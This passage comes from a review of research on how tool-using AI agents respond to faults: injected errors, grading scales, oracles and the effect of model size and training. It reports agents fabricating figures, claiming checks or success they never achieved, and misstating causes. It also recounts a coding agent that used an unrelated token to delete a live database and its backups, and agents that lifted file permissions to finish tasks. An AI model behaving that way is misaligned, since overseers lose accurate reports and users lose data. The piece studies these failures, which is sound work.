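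| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, standard | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, alerted | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

With the standard prompt, both models completed fewer than one task in ten when the fault was implicit. Whether the fault was temporary made little difference, even though a single retry would have fixed a temporary one. This is probably because an agent has to notice a bad value before it can decide to retry. When the fault was explicit, whether it was temporary made a large difference.

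With the alert, agents succeeded several times as often on implicit faults, whereas Kaynar and colleagues' honesty instruction did not help with truncated data. The alert prepared the agent for tool failures, while the honesty instruction told it not to make things up. The faults also differed, since a careful reader can see that a stock count of −12 is impossible, but the $32,000 figure looks plausible.

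Zhu and colleagues measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they were honest, so a failed run could have ended in a wrong answer, endless retries or an admission of failure. Their results support the finding that agents overlook hidden errors, but can't show how often agents then fabricate.

### A good tool and a wrong request

A tool can also work correctly and return the wrong data because the request was wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted the first tool call in each run and replaced one argument with another valid one. An agent that asked for the weather in London might receive the weather in Manchester.

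Gurram paired each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where every call in the altered run ran without an error, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. The agents could have recovered by noticing the mismatch and repeating the call, but they often used the result they were given.

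The error rate was 52.4% even without an injected fault. This was partly because the test software did not tell the models what arguments each tool expected, so many of their calls failed. Without this unaltered run for comparison, all the wrong answers in the altered runs would have looked like consequences of the injected fault.

Some agents reported tool results without running any tool. This happened in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, and the main cause was again the test software. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the software accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call. Any temperature in that answer was therefore invented, although no tool had failed. A programmer could prevent many of these answers by having the software run the tool before it accepts an answer.

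### Agents that act on a mistake

In most of these experiments, the harm was a wrong answer, which a user could still check. Agents that can delete files or run commands may do damage before they give any answer. Grigorev's database is one example, and two other incidents began with an error that the agent missed or handled badly. Such reports can't show how common these failures are, because people publish the dramatic ones.

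AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a case from July 2025 involving Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that the agent tried to create a folder and failed, but continued as if the folder existed. It then moved his files there, roughly like this:

```
mkdir archive            (fails)
move notes.txt archive   (renames notes.txt to "archive")
move plan.txt archive    (renames plan.txt to "archive")
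```

According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the Windows `move` command renames a file if the destination folder doesn't exist. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. The first command had failed, but the later ones appeared to work. Checking that the folder existed would have prevented the loss.

In the second incident, the agent did notice the error. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging (test) environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request to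 Railway, the company that hosted the data.

The volume contained the live database, Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, and both were deleted within nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies no longer had a record of.

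When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The deletion request is much better evidence of what went wrong, because it shows that the agent responded to a login problem by destroying data without asking anyone.

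Stopping and reporting the mismatch would have been an honest failure and would have done PocketOS very little harm. The error signal was clear, but it was not enough to keep the agent safe. Similarly, the HBase master that aborted because a record was already gone had detected a minor error and did far more damage in response.

Crane placed most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. The token had been created for managing web addresses, but it could also delete volumes, and Railway's interface required no confirmation. He argued that instructions to a model are only advice and that the systems it controls must enforce the limits. Grigorev reached a similar conclusion and turned on deletion protection, moved some backups outside Terraform's control and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reviews each plan and runs every destructive command himself.

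## How can an AI agent's behavior after a fault be graded?

Most of the experiments with broken tools graded an agent by its final answer. That works for a revenue total, but the agent at PocketOS did its damage before it gave anyone an answer. The CRASH scale covers harm to the rest of a system, but only for a single call that ends before the next test starts. The same problem had come up some years earlier with robots, because they act over time and can do harm without crashing.

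### From function calls to robots

*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of tests on 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, and unmanned vehicles for land, sea and air. The researchers, who included Koopman, used a tool that drew bad values from a prepared list, as Ballista had.

A robot's software consists of components, such as a map builder, a route planner and a wheel controller, that send each other messages over an internal network. Ballista's approach would be to make up a bad message and send it to one component. This rarely works well on a robot, because a component may ignore all other messages until it has completed a start-up exchange, and many components depend on feedback. For example, a controller reads the speed, adjusts the motor and reads the speed again, so replacing these readings with invented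 ones breaks the loop.

The researchers therefore let the system run normally and changed a few values in transit. Each test followed rules of this form:

```
for all messages of type A on channel X
between times t1 and t2,
set field f to value v
```

All other messages passed through unchanged and brought the system into realistic states, such as driving in reverse. One vehicle had a bug that appeared only in reverse. Its software compared the speed with the limit but did not account for reverse speeds being negative, so −30 would have counted as below a limit of 10.

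A vehicle that breaks its speed limit has neither crashed nor hung, so Ballista's oracle would have passed it. Hutchison and colleagues point out that such a vehicle can do far more harm near people than one whose software aborts and stops it. They therefore turned each system's safety requirements into rules that a monitor could check, such as that the robot must not move while its emergency stop is engaged. Another robot had code roughly like this:

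```
if (speed > limit)
    slow_down();
```

The researchers set the speed to NaN ("not a number"), the value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. A check of whether NaN exceeds a limit always returns false, so the software never detected that the robot was too fast, and the robot sped up indefinitely.

Hutchison and colleagues analyzed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. Crash and hang checks found 100 of them, or about 69%. Some of the systems had no safety specification, so testers could look for almost nothing except crashes and hangs, which makes the 69% weak evidence that these checks are enough. In one system with a specification, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without any crash or hang. The apparent share of bugs that cause no crash or hang therefore depends heavily on how much the tester knows about correct behavior.

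The bugs also support the decision to alter live messages. Of the 133 bugs the researchers could classify this way, 74 appeared only if other messages came before or after the bad value. Yet the bad input was often simple, and 42% of the bugs needed just one wrong value in one field. The researchers did not run other testing methods on the same systems, so they can't say how many of these bugs an ordinary test would have missed.

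Developers dismissed one bug report because they thought the input, an unlimited negative angle for a robot arm, was implausible. A few weeks later they triggered the bug by accident, and the arm badly damaged an expensive tool.

Fault-injection tests of AI agents work in much the same way, but the safety rules are harder to write. An engineer can specify a robot's speed limit before the test, whereas an agent may receive any request a user can put into words.

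### Applying the CRASH classes to an agent

The table below extends the CRASH classes to agents by analogy. It is not an established scale, since Koopman and colleagues defined the classes for system calls. The examples of endless retries and a false result come from *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of bug reports from four agent projects.

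| Class | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Causes damage beyond the task | After a login problem, a coding agent deletes a company's live database |
| Restart | Retries endlessly | Gemini CLI tries to replace text that isn't in the file, reads the file again and repeats the failed edit |
| Abort | Gives up | An agent can't open one file and stops, although a database it can read has the same figures |
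| Silent | Presents a false result as true | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes checks it made in a browser, but it never ran the tools |
| Hindering | Gives a wrong account of the cause | An agent receives garbled data and tells the user that it isn't allowed to view account balances |

Chen and colleagues collected 255 reports of bugs in which the harness, the software around a model, handles certain model outputs badly. Of these, 108 described silent errors, 71 crashes, 34 a raw error message in place of an answer, 33 retry loops and 9 hangs. Silent errors made up 42% of the reports, and their true share may be higher because users can't report failures they don't notice. The researchers also kept only reports that had attracted enough discussion or a proposed fix, so the counts reflect what users complained about as well as how agents fail.

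#### When giving up is right

When a bad argument makes `read` abort, that is a failure because `read` could have returned an error code. An agent that stops and explains the problem is closer to returning an error code than to aborting. Whether stopping was the best response depends on whether the agent had another way to finish the task.

The grade for an agent that reports "I could not get the data" should depend on whether it had an alternative route. Every task in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment had one, so an agent that gave up had usually missed something. Giving up was right in the experiment with fictional company records, because there was no alternative.

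Working around a fault can also be worse than giving up. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing the permissions on a file. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a permission denial rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This is a great improvement if the grade is based only on the answer. But if a company had locked the file on purpose, the agent would have removed a security control to finish its task.

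The Catastrophic class has a similar problem. An operating system keeps each task's memory separate, so a tester can tell when damage has spread beyond the task. The limits of an agent's task depend on what the user authorized, and often nobody has written that down.

#### Several classes in one run

One agent run can combine several kinds of failure, whereas a system call ends once and so gets one grade. For example, an agent can call an unavailable service twenty times (a Restart failure), make up a figure (Silent), and then wrongly tell the user that their password caused the delay (Hindering).

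*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts 48 incidents that caused financial loss, mostly because an agent set up more computing resources than necessary. The agents' work passed the syntax checks, so the failures were silent, and the bills were damage beyond the task. If a tester records only the most severe class, these incidents look the same as a noisy crash that someone could have stopped at once. Marking each class separately for every run is better, much as Koopman and colleagues reported a vector instead of one score.

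#### Different results from the same input

A Ballista test that failed once nearly always failed again when repeated, but agents are less predictable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes their correctness as a distribution instead of a single point, because the same request can produce different responses, several of which may be acceptable.

A single run can therefore reveal a failure but can't rule one out. If an agent fabricates with probability p after a certain fault, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no fabrication in n runs is:

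```
(1 − p)ⁿ
```

If an agent has a 10% chance of fabricating on each run, three runs will all show no fabrication 73% of the time. A tester needs 29 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Studies that pool many tasks can estimate an average rate from a few runs of each, but this gives little information about any particular task.

#### The harness affects the grade

Chen and colleagues found that the same kind of model output led to different failures in different projects. When a model gave a tool an unexpected argument, LangChain, a framework for building agents, usually passed on the resulting exception, and 11 of its 12 reports of this kind described a crash. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model for another try, and 13 of its 29 reports described a retry loop. In CrewAI, another framework, 5 of 7 reports described the raw error message appearing as output.

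A CRASH grade therefore describes a model and its harness together. Changing only the harness may turn a crash into a retry loop without making the model better at choosing arguments.

#### Grading the consequences instead

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) grades failures by their consequences, using four levels adapted from MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard:

- A catastrophic failure compromises the entire process, and automated work must stop.
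- A critical failure produces materially wrong results or misses something important, and a person must review them before anyone relies on them.
- A marginal failure produces worse but usable results.
- A negligible failure has little effect.

Grading by harm avoids some of the difficulties with CRASH, because a run that retries, invents a figure and misreports the cause can still get a single grade. But the tester has to know how the answer is used. The $32,000 revenue total might be a critical failure if a manager uses it to set a budget and a negligible one in a training exercise. In a laboratory, nobody uses the answer, so a scale of observable behavior such as CRASH is easier to apply.

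Neither scale measures how often a failure occurs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates severity from frequency and cites aviation certification, which aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Experiments on agents are far too small to demonstrate a rate that low. The standard 95% upper limit on the rate of an event that never occurred in n independent trials is 3/n, so even if none of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 faulted runs had ended in catastrophic failure, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 700.

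### Who decides whether a result is false?

Grading requires an oracle, and the failure classes differ in how much information about the task that oracle needs. A program can detect a crashed session or a hang without any such information. It can also detect a retry loop if the agent repeats exactly the same action, although Chen and colleagues note that loops are harder to recognize when the agent rewords each attempt.

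Identifying Silent and Hindering failures requires independent knowledge of the right answer or the real cause, so Kropp and colleagues left both classes out of Ballista. For an agent, the relevant evidence may be outside the final response. In one of the Codex reports, the harness shortened a long conversation into a summary that left out the files the agent had already edited. The agent then made a new plan as if it had just started, and the user could spot the mistake only by comparing the conversation with the files.

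Fault injection is particularly helpful with Hindering failures because testers know which fault they injected. If an agent blames a missing permission for an injected timeout, the tester knows the agent is wrong. In everyday use, nobody may know the cause until an engineer has investigated.

#### Checking against a known answer

The simplest way to get ground truth is to choose tasks with an exact answer. In the test that accompanies *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), an agent must find how many of 400 catalog records match two or three conditions. The correct number comes from the data the researchers loaded into the catalog. An answer is "correct" if it gives this number, "wrong" if it gives any other number and "unknown" if it gives none, so no one has to interpret it.

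The catalog returns only a count, so the agent cannot read the records to check a filter itself. This makes the grading precise but the task unlike most real work. The "unknown" grade covers both an honest report and a false excuse, so the test can identify Silent failures but not Hindering ones.

For tasks that change something, a tester can check the environment instead of the answer. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the environment's state shows it hasn't. The study covered 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and 1,879 runs of AppWorld, in which coding agents operate simulated apps. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failed runs in the τ²-bench domains where only the agent could act on the system, and 3% in the telecom domain, where the simulated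 customer could act too.

Advani also tested whether language models could identify false successes without access to the environment's state. He scored them by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of false successes from other runs. No combination of the five models and five kinds of prompt he tried exceeded 0.65 on τ²-bench, even with the full task specification. The models tended to classify runs that ended in confident language as successes.

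Simple detectors based on the frequency of particular terms did much better, scoring 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld on tasks that were not in their training data. Advani recommends using them to choose which runs to examine more closely. A developer must still train them first on runs with known outcomes, and a new kind of task may need new training data.

#### When two judges disagree

Kaynar and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model as a judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each graded the same 216 runs, first by sorting them into behavior categories such as retry loop, drift from the goal and fabrication. They chose the same category for 67% of the runs. The models then compared each final answer with the known correct one and graded it as correct, a fabrication or an honest failure, and they agreed on 94% of the runs.

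Some agreement happens by chance, especially when there are few categories. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Kappa is 0 if the judges agree as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.58 for the behavior categories and 0.91 for answers checked against the truth. Because kappa accounts for chance agreement, the difference is not just a result of having fewer categories to choose from.

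A likely reason for the poor agreement is that one run can fit several behavior categories. If an agent drifts from its goal during a retry loop and then invents an answer, two careful judges may choose different labels. They are much less likely to disagree about whether an answer of $32,000 is wrong when the correct total is $48,750.

High agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right. Both models come from the same company as Claude Opus 5.5, which produced the published grades, so they may make the same mistakes. Known answers limit the errors the judges can share, but the behavior categories have no known answers to check against.

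#### Faults in the oracle

An oracle is also software, so it can have faults. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose oracle computes the expected result by running a reference solution in the same environment the agent uses. When the task is to cancel an order, for example, the oracle cancels it to determine the correct final state of the database, and must then restore the database. If it doesn't, the order may already be canceled when the oracle checks the agent's work, and an agent that did nothing could pass.

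The study tests for such mistakes by applying mutation testing to the benchmark. It plants seven kinds of defect in the oracle, one at a time, and checks whether an audit detects them. With one defect, the oracle never restores the changed data. With another, it restores the data only if everything went well, and with a third, it passes every agent. The unmodified oracle serves as a control to show whether the audit raises false alarms.

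Outside the laboratory, people may have to serve as the oracle and judge whether an agent's output is correct. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of silent failures in one working agent system. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they stopped 87% from happening again. Having a person read the output was the best way to detect failures. In the kind of failure that most worried the researchers, a chain of small errors ended in a fluent report about a crisis that did not exist. One system is little evidence about others, but the result is consistent with the bug reports that Chen and colleagues studied, in which users often had to find silent errors by hand.

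### Did the evidence arrive in time?

Even a perfect check of the final answer doesn't show whether an agent ignored evidence or never had any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a tester can say an agent ignored evidence only if the evidence reached the agent before it first used the false fact.

Their main example is an airline task. A customer asks an agent to change a flight, and the test software blocks the update but still returns "status: success". The reservation remains unchanged, and the agent can discover this by looking it up. Two runs might then go as follows:

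1. In run A, the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed. It looks up the reservation afterwards and sees the old flight.
2. In run B, the agent looks up the reservation first and sees the old flight. It then tells the customer that the flight has been changed.

Both agents make the same false statement, but only the agent in run B makes it despite evidence to the contrary. The agent in run A trusts a confirmation it has no specific reason to doubt, although it could have checked before replying. In a third kind of run, the agent never looks up the reservation.

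#### How the test works

He and colleagues built 120 cases from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, 30 for each of four faults. For every case, they confirmed that an agent using only its normal tools could find the contradicting evidence before it needed the false fact. They also tested a model on a faulted case only if it had solved the same task without the fault, to reduce the chance of mistaking general incompetence for a response to the fault.

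They then recorded two moments in each run: T_E, when the agent had received enough evidence to contradict the false fact, and T_S, when it first used that fact, or a corrected version of it, in a message or an action. The evidence was in time if T_E came before T_S. The agent "adopted" the fault if it treated the false fact as true at any point in the run.

For the blocked airline update, 101 of 141 runs adopted the fault. The agent saw the unchanged reservation in time in 17 of these 101 runs, saw it too late in 27, and never saw it in 57. An evaluator who counted all 101 as ignored evidence would be wrong about 84 of them.

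The published results for each model also make it possible to work out how many runs did *not* adopt the fault:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| After first use | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

Agents avoided the mistake in 70% of the runs where they checked in time and in none of the runs where they didn't. This doesn't prove that checking prevented the mistake, because the models that checked most often may also have been more careful in other ways. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna checked in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't check in any of its 30.

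Better evidence comes from a further experiment, in which He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to look up the reservation again. The number of runs in which the evidence arrived in time fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. So a small change to a tool's interface can change an agent's grade considerably, even when the model and fault stay the same.

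The timing of the evidence also varied between repeated runs of the same case with the same model. In 11 of 89 combinations of case and model, it changed category, for instance from timely to late. A tester therefore has to record the timing in every run rather than infer it from the design of the case.

#### Evidence in plain sight

For another fault, the test software changed the return date of a round trip to an earlier one that conflicted with the outbound flight in the same record. The agent therefore had evidence that the date was false before using it, but adopted it in all 149 runs.

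This is a much clearer case of overlooked evidence than the airline update. It also shows a limit of the timing rule, which establishes that the agent had the evidence but not that it recognized the contradiction. An agent has to compare the two dates to see the problem, whereas an unchanged reservation directly contradicts the claim that the flight has changed.

#### Preventing, revising and repairing

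He and colleagues also checked whether agents still endorsed the false claim at the end of the run. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation too late, 26 had stopped endorsing the claim by then. Of the 17 that saw it in time and adopted the fault anyway, 14 still endorsed it.

A tester who looked only at the end of each run would grade the late group much higher, even though all of its members had already given the customer false information or acted on it. For this reason, He and colleagues distinguish between preventing an error, revising a false belief and repairing the effects. In the airline task, an agent prevents the error by checking before it replies. It revises the belief by telling the customer that the change did not go through, and it repairs the effects only when the customer has the right flight. The final stance shows whether the agent revised its belief, but not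 whether it repaired the effects.

#### Can a model recover the timing?

Finding the moment when an agent first relied on a false fact takes careful reading. Three people independently reviewed 120 faulted runs, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The three agreed almost perfectly on whether an agent had adopted the fault (kappa = 0.97). Precise definitions probably helped, because the reviewers had to look for one particular false fact instead of choosing a general label such as "drift".

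Automatic methods did worse. The researchers gave a language model a description of the fault and what would contradict it, and asked whether the agent had relied on the false fact and at which step. The model identified the exact step in 49% of the relevant runs. It also wrongly reported reliance in 16 of the 20 judged runs where the agent had not relied on the false fact. In those runs, the model apparently detected that something was wrong and treated that as evidence of reliance.

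AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing failed runs, identified 93% of adoptions when the evidence arrived in time and 90% when it arrived late. It identified only 9% when the evidence never arrived, probably because nothing in the record of those runs contradicted the false confirmation.

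## Do more capable models, or models trained on failures, handle faults better?

An agent that solves more tasks with working tools will usually also solve more when some tools fail. This alone doesn't mean it handles faults better, because it started from a higher score. But there is evidence that two agents can do equally well with working tools and very differently with broken ones, and that training can improve either capability or fault handling without improving the other. Either finding would show that fault handling is distinct from capability.

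### Three ways to compare agents

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, once with working tools and once with faults. These numbers are made up:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without faults | 80 | 50 |
| Solved with faults | 48 | 40 |
| Share of the fault-free score retained | 60% | 80% |
| Fabrications with faults | 30 | 5 |

Agent A finishes more tasks in both conditions, so it is the better choice if someone checks every answer. Agent B's completion rate falls less when tools break, and it rarely makes anything up, which matters more if nobody checks.

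*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses the retained share as its measure of fault robustness, with a cap at 1 for agents that happen to do better with faults than without:

```
fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)
```

Chance can distort comparisons of this kind. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks and checked whether each run ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% after a timeout. Of the four faults he tried, only removing a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

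Another problem is that many tests give every tool call a fixed chance of failing, so an agent that makes more calls meets more faults. If that chance is 20%, an agent that needs five calls has a 67% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.8⁵), and one that needs ten has an 89% chance. An agent that plans better can need fewer calls, and so retain more of its score without being any better at handling faults.

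More capable agents also make fewer mistakes of their own. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that on long tasks, accuracy per step rises with model size, though with diminishing returns, and that agents rarely recover after a first error. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake, compared with 8% for an agent at 95%. Neither figure measures what the agent does after a mistake.

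### Faults modeled on real bug reports

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that model size doesn't help agents handle faults. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The researchers built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between agents and tools and interferes with the tools' responses.

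To choose a realistic mix of faults, they collected discussions from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and had a language model classify 57,240 of them. About three quarters described no failure. They based the weights in the mix on 13,824 classified failures, of which 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or malformed results, and 9.7% were delays or hangs. Over 91% of the failures were permanent, meaning they recurred until someone fixed the cause.

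The experiment used 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each combination ran three times without the injector, three times with an injector that changed nothing, and three times with injected faults, 1,350 runs in total. A language model graded how well each run completed its task. With faults, the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Runs that timed out or crashed scored zero, but the drop was almost as large (57%, compared with 60%) among runs that finished in both conditions.

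The larger model did not retain a larger share of its score than the smaller one. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 39 percentage points worse to 37 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial benefit.

The two models did almost equally well without faults, scoring 8.37 and 8.13 with the idle injector, and their ranking reversed when the injector was absent. The tasks were too easy to separate them, so the experiment compared models that differed in size but hardly in capability, at least on these tasks.

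The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults (91.1% compared with 95.6%). Of its 20 unfinished runs, 18 hit the 50-minute time limit. Both models ran on consumer Apple computers, where the larger one was probably slower, so this gap may have little to do with fault handling. When the larger model finished, its answers scored somewhat higher (3.68 compared with 3.26).

The results also give almost no evidence about retrying, because only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent. If a permanent error blocks the only source of a number, even a perfect agent can't complete the task, and it would probably get a low completion score for honestly reporting the problem. Iannillo and colleagues call their mix of faults a stress profile, partly because people are more likely to report bugs that persist.

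Some runs also did well without using the tools, which can make an agent look robust when it never encountered a fault. In one, the larger model worked out a series of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Answers like this were only slightly more common with faults (27 of 450 runs) than with the injector idle (21 of 450).

### The same score without faults, different scores with them

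Larger models did show an advantage in a test where recovery was usually possible. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added faults to existing benchmarks. Each call to a working tool had a 60% chance of a normal response, but there were at most five random faults per task and no more than two in a row from the same tool, so an agent that kept trying could often recover.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed in two of the ten sets. The retail tasks are simulated customer-service conversations, and the function-calling tasks require a series of tool calls over several turns.

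| Model | Retail, no faults | Retail, faults | Share retained | Function calling, no faults | Function calling, faults | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.9 | 25.2 | 35% | 31.5 | 13.5 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 41.9 | 63% | 26.0 | 14.5 | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2 | 49.1 | 70% | 39.5 | 19.0 | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7 | 58.8 | 81% | 59.5 | 26.0 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0 | 54.1 | 73% | 50.0 | 29.0 | 58% |
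| GLM-4.7 | 72.7 | 43.8 | 60% | 77.5 | 38.5 | 50% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 71.0 | 61.3 | 86% | 81.5 | 54.5 | 67% |

On the retail tasks, all seven models scored within 7 points of each other without faults, but up to 36 points apart with them. Nobody could have predicted the scores with faults from the scores without them. This is good evidence that an ordinary benchmark score doesn't show how well a model handles faults.

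Among the four Qwen models, the larger ones retained more of their retail scores when tools failed. On function calling, the largest model did much better than the 8B and 32B models without faults, but it retained only 44% of its score when tools failed, a smaller share than either. It still completed the most tasks of the four with faults. Whether larger models handle faults better therefore depends here on the task and on whether one counts completed tasks or the retained share. The smallest model was also a version trained to reason at length, so size was not the only difference, and Chen, Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the results as a scaling law.

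Zhu and colleagues fitted a trend across the six open-weight models in their experiment. Each tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 17.85 percentage points in tasks completed without faults, but only 4.88 points in the recovery rate. Recovery meant retrying after a temporary fault, finding another route, or stopping when there was none.

So recovery improved with size, but more slowly. The exact ratio means little, because the models came from several developers and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model completed about as many fault-free tasks as a 27-billion-parameter one (42.0% and 42.25%). Most models also recovered from hidden faults so rarely that there was little variation to explain.

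The prompt made a large difference to the commercial models in the same experiment. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 21.9% across the four types of fault and GPT-5.5 averaged 31.2%, although Claude did better without faults. With the prompt that warned of tool failures, they were almost equal, at 42.0% and 43.6%. A low retained share can therefore result from the lack of a warning as well as from a limited ability to handle faults.

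### Reliability across model generations

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports better fault handling than any of these experiments. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. When the researchers injected interface, login and tool-calling errors with a probability of 20%, most models kept nearly all their accuracy.

The paper is better known for finding that overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years while accuracy rose much faster. The overall reliability score averages consistency between runs, how well a model's confidence predicts its success, and robustness, of which fault robustness is only one part. The slow progress mainly reflects agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next, or do worse when a request is reworded, so it is not evidence that models handle broken tools badly.

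The near-perfect fault scores are hard to compare with the 60% drop in MCP-Injector, because the faults behind those scores were probably easier to handle. They were less frequent, and most were explicitly signaled. The paper also acknowledges that its tests cover only some of the changes an agent might meet in practice.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), an earlier benchmark, found little difference between two models but a possible difference between two ways of running them. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in 1,280 runs on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. Overall, the models were within one percentage point of each other, although GPT-4o cost 82 times as much. Price is a poor measure of capability, so this result doesn't show that more capable models handle faults no better.

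Gupta also compared ReAct, in which an agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which adds a written critique after each failure. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67.3%). The critiques may have hurt recovery, but with so few faults, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in Reflexion's favor to about 30 in ReAct's. Both models in the study are much less capable than those of late 2026.

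#### Does more reasoning help?

Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they respond, with ordinary models from the same families. After a fault, the reasoning models were 10.4 percentage points more likely to change their next action but 9.3 points less likely to treat the tool's result as a problem. The two groups recovered about equally often.

This seems contradictory, since an agent that changes its plan has presumably noticed something. The way Kraishan measured noticing may explain it. A language model judged whether the agent had noticed a problem from what the agent wrote after the tool responded, so a reasoning model that spotted the problem while thinking and then just tried another tool would have counted as not noticing. The lack of any difference in recovery doesn't depend on this judgment, but it comes from only three pairs of models.

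### More recoveries, but not always fewer fabrications

A retained share counts an honest failure and a fabrication as the same loss. Kaynar and colleagues, whose experiment injected faults into tasks that all had an alternative route, separated them. Their results for each model show why this matters:

| Model | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure | Fabrications as a share of runs that did not end correctly |
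|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |

The two stronger models found the right answer far more often than either Llama model. But Claude Haiku, which recovered about twice as often as Llama-3.1-70B, fabricated just as often. When it didn't recover, it was about as likely to assert something false as to admit the problem.

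DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku are the most useful comparison because their recovery rates were within 5 points of each other, while their fabrication rates differed by a factor of more than three. With 525 runs per model, chance is unlikely to explain that difference. Something other than the ability to get around a fault must have caused it, such as how the developers trained each model to respond when it lacks an answer, but the experiment can't identify the cause.

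The lack of fault-free results also makes it impossible to tell how much of its performance each model retained. DeepSeek-V4 had a low overall fabrication rate, but it still fabricated in 27.2% of runs with truncated data. Self-repair, however, did depend on the model. Being allowed to change file permissions helped DeepSeek-V4 greatly, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers after a permission error only from 0% to 4.2%.

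### Training with broken tools

If more capable models don't reliably handle faults well, developers could train for fault handling directly. *PALADIN* (2025) argues that existing training methods rarely do this, because they don't deliberately expose agents to tool failures. Its own method trains a model on complete examples of recovery. According to Kraishan's summary, this raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%.

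In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful behavior more likely. If every tool works during training, the model never earns a reward for handling a fault.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, changed this as follows:

1. The model makes 64 attempts at each task. In some of them, never more than half, another model adds noise.
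2. The noise can affect the tools, which return errors, cut-off results, false information or irrelevant detail. It can also affect the simulated user, who may be vague, change their mind or ramble.
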